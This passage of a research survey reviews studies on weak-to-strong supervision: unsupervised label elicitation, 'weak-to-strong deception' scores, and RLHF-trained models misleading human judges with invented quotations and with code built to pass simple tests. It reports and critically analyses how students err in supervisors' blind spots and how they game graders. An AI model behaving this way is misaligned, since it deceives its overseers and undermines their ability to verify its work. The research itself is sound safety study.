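The drift penalty limits this exploitation, known as reward hacking. Zhu and colleagues explain that too weak a penalty still allows it, while too strong a penalty leaves the policy almost unchanged. Because the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved, it also holds back real improvements.

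### An assistant trained without human preference labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested reinforcement learning on labels that the strong model had produced for itself. The labeling method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels, favoring those that the pretrained model can predict from the other labeled examples and ruling out contradictions such as A being better than B and B being better than A.

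The paper's example statements include "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labeling both statements true is logically consistent, and so is labeling both false. The pretrained model assigns a higher probability to both being true because it already has some concept of harmlessness, so ICM selects those labels.

On a public set of comparisons between assistant responses, Llama models trained on ICM's labels reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for those trained on human labels. Labels as accurate as ICM's but with randomly placed errors gave worse results across the benchmarks, as in Tao and Li's experiment with flipped labels.

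The researchers then applied the method at a larger scale to Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labeled which response was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs, and the team trained a reward model on these labels. They trained a second reward model on production-quality human labels. They used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, and a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded the two assistants. The assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

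The reward models were less evenly matched. The one trained on human labels was more accurate on average on RewardBench, a benchmark of fixed comparisons, and reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the others were close to guessing. Accuracy on fixed pairs again predicted the final policy's quality poorly, although this time the less accurate reward model did better than its accuracy would suggest. Another reward model from the same developer graded the assistants, and it may miss some of the same problems that the label-free model misses. The human labels still had the advantage in math and coding, where answers are easier to judge objectively.

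ICM also works only for concepts that are already salient in the pretrained model. When the researchers tested an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method could not recover it.

### What a weak supervisor can still add

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes its approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak human supervision. If this approach works, a weak supervisor may be unnecessary.

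The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats methods like ICM as a search for the set of answers that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model. It argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide for this search because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. This supports using the model's own knowledge, but the most likely set of answers may not be the one its developers want.

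*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers tested several ways of drawing out a model's judgments without labels for the task, including a method related to ICM that uses less compute and produces similarly accurate labels. One dataset contained public statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statements were true, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. On math problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgments as on math.

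Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so the full ICM procedure might do better. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

Even a poor supervisor could help here. Suppose a strong model can sort 1,000 statements either by truth or by political leaning, and the two are unrelated. A supervisor who judges truth correctly 60% of the time, with random mistakes, will agree with about 600 of the truth-based labels and about 500 of the leaning-based ones. Chance would shift either number by only about 16, so the supervisor's answers clearly identify the truth-based set. Anthropic's posterior-label method similarly uses weak labels to correct the student's own estimates.

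This works only if the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the feature that misleads the model. A supervisor who tends to believe claims from one political side could agree more often with the labels based on political leaning than with the true ones, and would then point the strong model to the wrong set just as clearly.

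## Errors where the weak supervisor cannot judge

Average scores do not show where a student's errors fall, so a student that errs mainly on questions its supervisor cannot judge could look well trained until someone relied on it. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested reward models and policies for this pattern, which they call weak-to-strong deception.

### How the deception score works

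Yang and colleagues first trained the supervisor and the strong model separately on correct labels, then tested both on the same preference pairs. They count a pair as known to a model if the model gives the correct response a probability of at least 0.75. A pair counts as unknown whether the model is unsure or confidently wrong. This divides the pairs into four regions: known to both models, known only to the strong model, known only to the weak model, and known to neither.

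The student's main goal was harmlessness, which meant preferring the less harmful of two responses. Yang and colleagues then added a conflicting goal, either explicitly or implicitly. In the explicit version, an extra loss term rewarded the student whenever it favored the harmful response during training, pushing it further in that direction. The implicit version added training pairs about helpfulness, since a helpful answer to a dangerous request is often harmful. The reference was another student trained on the weak labels without a conflicting goal.

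A pair is newly wrong if the reference student gets it right and the student with the conflicting goal gets it wrong. The deception score is

newly wrong pairs that only the strong model knows ÷ all newly wrong pairs

Suppose a test on 4,000 pairs gave these invented counts:

| Region | Test pairs | Newly wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both models know | 1,400 | 60 |
| Only the strong model knows | 800 | 120 |
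| Only the weak model knows | 200 | 30 |
| Neither model knows | 1,600 | 90 |
| Total | 4,000 | 300 |

The score is 120 ÷ 300 = 0.40. The region covered only by the strong model's knowledge holds 800 of the 4,000 pairs (0.20), so the new errors in this example fall there twice as often as they would if spread evenly.

Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as a sign of deception, because they think a conflicting goal should reduce the student's accuracy in this region last. But accuracy losses that were spread evenly would also give a positive score unless the region was empty, so a score means little unless it is compared with the region's size.

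### What Yang and colleagues found

The team split a harmlessness dataset into three parts of 4,000 pairs each, one for training on correct labels, one for the supervisor to label and one for testing. In the implicit version, the student also trained on 4,000 helpfulness pairs with human labels. The reward models came from the GPT-2 and OPT families, with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The policy experiments also used Mistral-7B and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. The team trained the policies with DPO or SimPO, a related method that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and does not need a copy of the starting model.

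In reward modeling, all the deception scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor. Scores were higher with more capable students and lower with more capable supervisors. The policies showed the same pattern. The team also compared Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models of the same size and concluded that the scores depend on capability, not only on the number of parameters.

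Confident labels improved average quality in the policy-training experiments, but they did little to solve this problem. Yang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the supervisor gave the correct response a probability of at least 0.75, and scores did not reliably improve. This filter already uses the correct answers, so a realistic version would probably do no better. They also weighted each pair by the supervisor's confidence, with the formula Afzali and colleagues later used, but this also helped little.

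Bootstrapping worked somewhat better, although it had brought no gain on preferences in OpenAI's preliminary tests. Adding an intermediate model between the weak model and Mistral-7B lowered the deception scores and raised accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model can judge some cases that the weak model cannot, so fewer cases lack a competent judge.

The policy results call for some caution because weak-to-strong generalization often failed in those experiments. With the two smallest GPT-2 supervisors, students trained with SimPO were less accurate than their supervisors. Each experiment also used only one training run.

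### Whether the students deceive anyone

Deceiving someone usually means intentionally leading them to believe something false. In these experiments, the supervisor labels the pairs before the student trains on them, and the two never interact again. The score measures where the student's errors fall, which could result from deception or from simpler causes.

One simpler cause, which Yang and colleagues do not discuss, follows from the loss function in the explicit version. Let q be the weak label for the harmless response, p the student's probability for it, and d the student's score for the harmless response minus its score for the harmful one. The slope of the ordinary loss with respect to d is p − q. When p is below 0.5, the reward for harmful predictions adds 0.5 × p, because the main experiments set the strength of the conflict to 0.5. For a student just below 0.5, the total slope is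 about

0.5 − q + 0.25 = 0.75 − q

Training moves d opposite to the slope. If the supervisor is unsure and q = 0.55, the slope is +0.20, so training lowers d and pushes the student toward the harmful response. If the supervisor is confident and q = 0.95, the slope is −0.20, so training raises d and pushes the student back toward the harmless response. The student's harmful errors can therefore concentrate where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student has no model of what the supervisor knows. If the student treats similar pairs alike, the same pattern will appear on new pairs.

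The direction changes at q = 0.75, which is also the threshold Yang and colleagues use to count a pair as known. They found the same trends with thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, so the results do not depend on the two values being equal.

A student that imitates an unsure supervisor also ends up close to 0.5 itself, where a small push is enough to change its answer. Yang and colleagues' own example of deception fits this. A user asks how to steal electricity, and the models give the harmless response these probabilities:

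- 0.43 for the weak model
- 0.99 for the strong model trained on correct labels
- 0.53 for the student without a conflicting goal
- 0.30 for the student that also trained on helpfulness pairs

The reference student was barely right to begin with.

One good reply open to Yang and colleagues is that the effect also appears when the student receives plain choices, as it does with SimPO and DPO, so the student cannot simply read the supervisor's confidence from each label. However, a supervisor makes more mistakes where it is unsure. If it picks the harmless response on 55% of a certain kind of pair, the average label for those pairs is still 0.55, and a student that treats them alike gets much the same training signal. Removing the wrong and unsure labels does not solve this, because the student then has no harmlessness training on such pairs to oppose the helpfulness data.

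The other reply is that the design rules out errors that merely come from wrong weak labels, because it compares against a student trained without conflict. This is a real strength. Yang and colleagues also compared students trained without any conflict with models trained on correct labels, and they acknowledge that copied mistakes could explain the pattern in that comparison. But the reference student does not rule out the push described above, or chance, since two training runs can give different results on pairs near 0.5 even when both have the same goal. Training a second reference student from a different random starting point would show how large a score chance alone produces.

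As evidence that stronger models are more prone to deceive, the team notes that the score grew faster than the share of pairs that only the strong model knows. But this could happen even if the student's tendencies stayed the same. Suppose the supervisor does not know half of all pairs, and the new errors spread evenly over that half. If a stronger model raises the share that only it knows from 20% to 30% of all pairs, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.60, a gain of 20 points compared with 10 for the share.

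An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the harmless response the same label, say 0.65, on every pair, regardless of what the supervisor knows. Among pairs that the strong model finds equally easy, new errors should then no longer be more common where the supervisor is unsure. If they still were, the student would have to be using something other than the labels. With a capable student, researchers could also keep the labels fixed and vary only what the prompt says about who will check the response. If the student misbehaved more when it expected a less knowledgeable checker, that would be much stronger evidence of deception.

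The supervisor would miss these errors whatever their cause, so the practical risk does not depend on what they are called. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since better labels could fix a problem in the loss function but might not stop a student that searches for gaps in its supervision.

### Confident errors in the supervisor's blind spots

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measure what they call blind-spot deception. This is the share of the pairs a student gets wrong on which the student gives the correct response a probability below 0.25 while the supervisor gives it a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The measure needs neither a conflicting goal nor a strong ceiling, and they say it does not prove strategic intent.

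The supervisor was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the student an 8-billion-parameter one. Each was trained either by imitating preferred responses or by reinforcement learning, which gives four combinations. The team tested each combination on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets:

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.002 | 0.023 |
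| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

The highest figure, 0.457, came from training both models with reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, the same combination scored 0.073, less than half the figure with an imitation-trained supervisor. A broader measure, which also counts confident student errors on which the supervisor was confidently wrong, helps explain the difference between datasets. With these errors included, the figure for the two models trained by reinforcement learning rises to 0.300 on HH-RLHF, but only to 0.486 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, most of that student's confident errors in the broader count therefore matched confident errors by its supervisor.

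Osooli and colleagues found that blind-spot deception was highest where the student's confidence varied most. The rank correlation was 0.929 across the eight settings and 0.893 without the most extreme one. They suggest using this variance as an early warning. Some of the correlation probably comes from how blind-spot deception is defined, since a student whose probabilities all stay close to 0.5 cannot make a confident error. The team also acknowledges that eight settings are very few.

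A more basic problem is that the students had learned little about the preferences. They got between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs wrong, an accuracy of 44% to 53%, which is close to guessing. The student with the 0.457 score was confidently wrong on about 1,070 pairs in the supervisor's blind spots, but it was also wrong on nearly half of all pairs. This looks more like poorly grounded confidence than selective misbehavior by a capable student.

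These figures cannot be compared with Yang and colleagues' scores, even though both lie between 0 and 1 and both papers use the word deception. Yang and colleagues divide by the errors that appear only with a conflicting goal, while Osooli and colleagues divide by all errors. Yang and colleagues require the strong model to know the answer when trained on correct labels, but they count errors where the student is only slightly wrong. Osooli and colleagues require the student to be confidently wrong, whether or not a model of that size could have learned the answer. The electricity example counts under Yang and colleagues' definition but not under Osooli and colleagues', because the student's probability of 0.30 is above the 0.25 cutoff.

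### When people are the judges

Both of these studies use a small model as the supervisor. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people instead in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models by reinforcement learning on two tasks with known answers and asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' responses. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The team chose this reward because people in a pilot study checked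 programs mostly with a few simple tests.

For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code. After training, the evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong overall and how often they accepted an incorrect output:

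| Task and reward | Wrong judgments, before | Wrong judgments, after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before | Incorrect outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, which suggests they had not become careless. The later programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the passages, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented quotations. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct outputs, the models misled people far less.

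Later work has weakened the passage results considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward models did not see the passages at all. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. When they used a newer Llama model, gave the full passages to both the trained model and the reward model, and made some smaller changes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

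Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often that happens in ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's information was limited on purpose, because real judges also lack the time to check long texts.

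That defense is reasonable for the judge but not for the policy. A strong student is supposed to have knowledge its supervisor cannot check, but this policy usually had no way to find the right answer. The most relevant test would give the full passage to the policy but not to the reward model. Wen and colleagues withheld the necessary information from both, and Chandna and colleagues gave it either to both or to neither.

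The programming result is more informative because it shows people accepting programs shaped to pass the simple checks they tend to make. However, the code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, and nobody has rerun the experiment with that fixed. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026, Forbes Australia) reports that Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, also warned in his November 2026 Hinton Lectures that models are learning to game the process that grades them.

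### Asking for criticism instead of a verdict

A supervisor that cannot tell which response is better may still notice a missing step. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticize a stronger model's answer, then had the stronger model revise it. They tested science questions (GPQA), competition math (AIME) and instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval), but not preference pairs. First-attempt accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA, from 71.7% to 75.0% on AIME and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval. Some of the gain may come from having a second try, since the comparison model did not revise its answers, and even deliberately chosen bad critiques gave 68.3% on IFEval. Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model on the critiques, but kept only those that led to a correct revision. Selecting them requires the answers, which a weak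 supervisor would lack.
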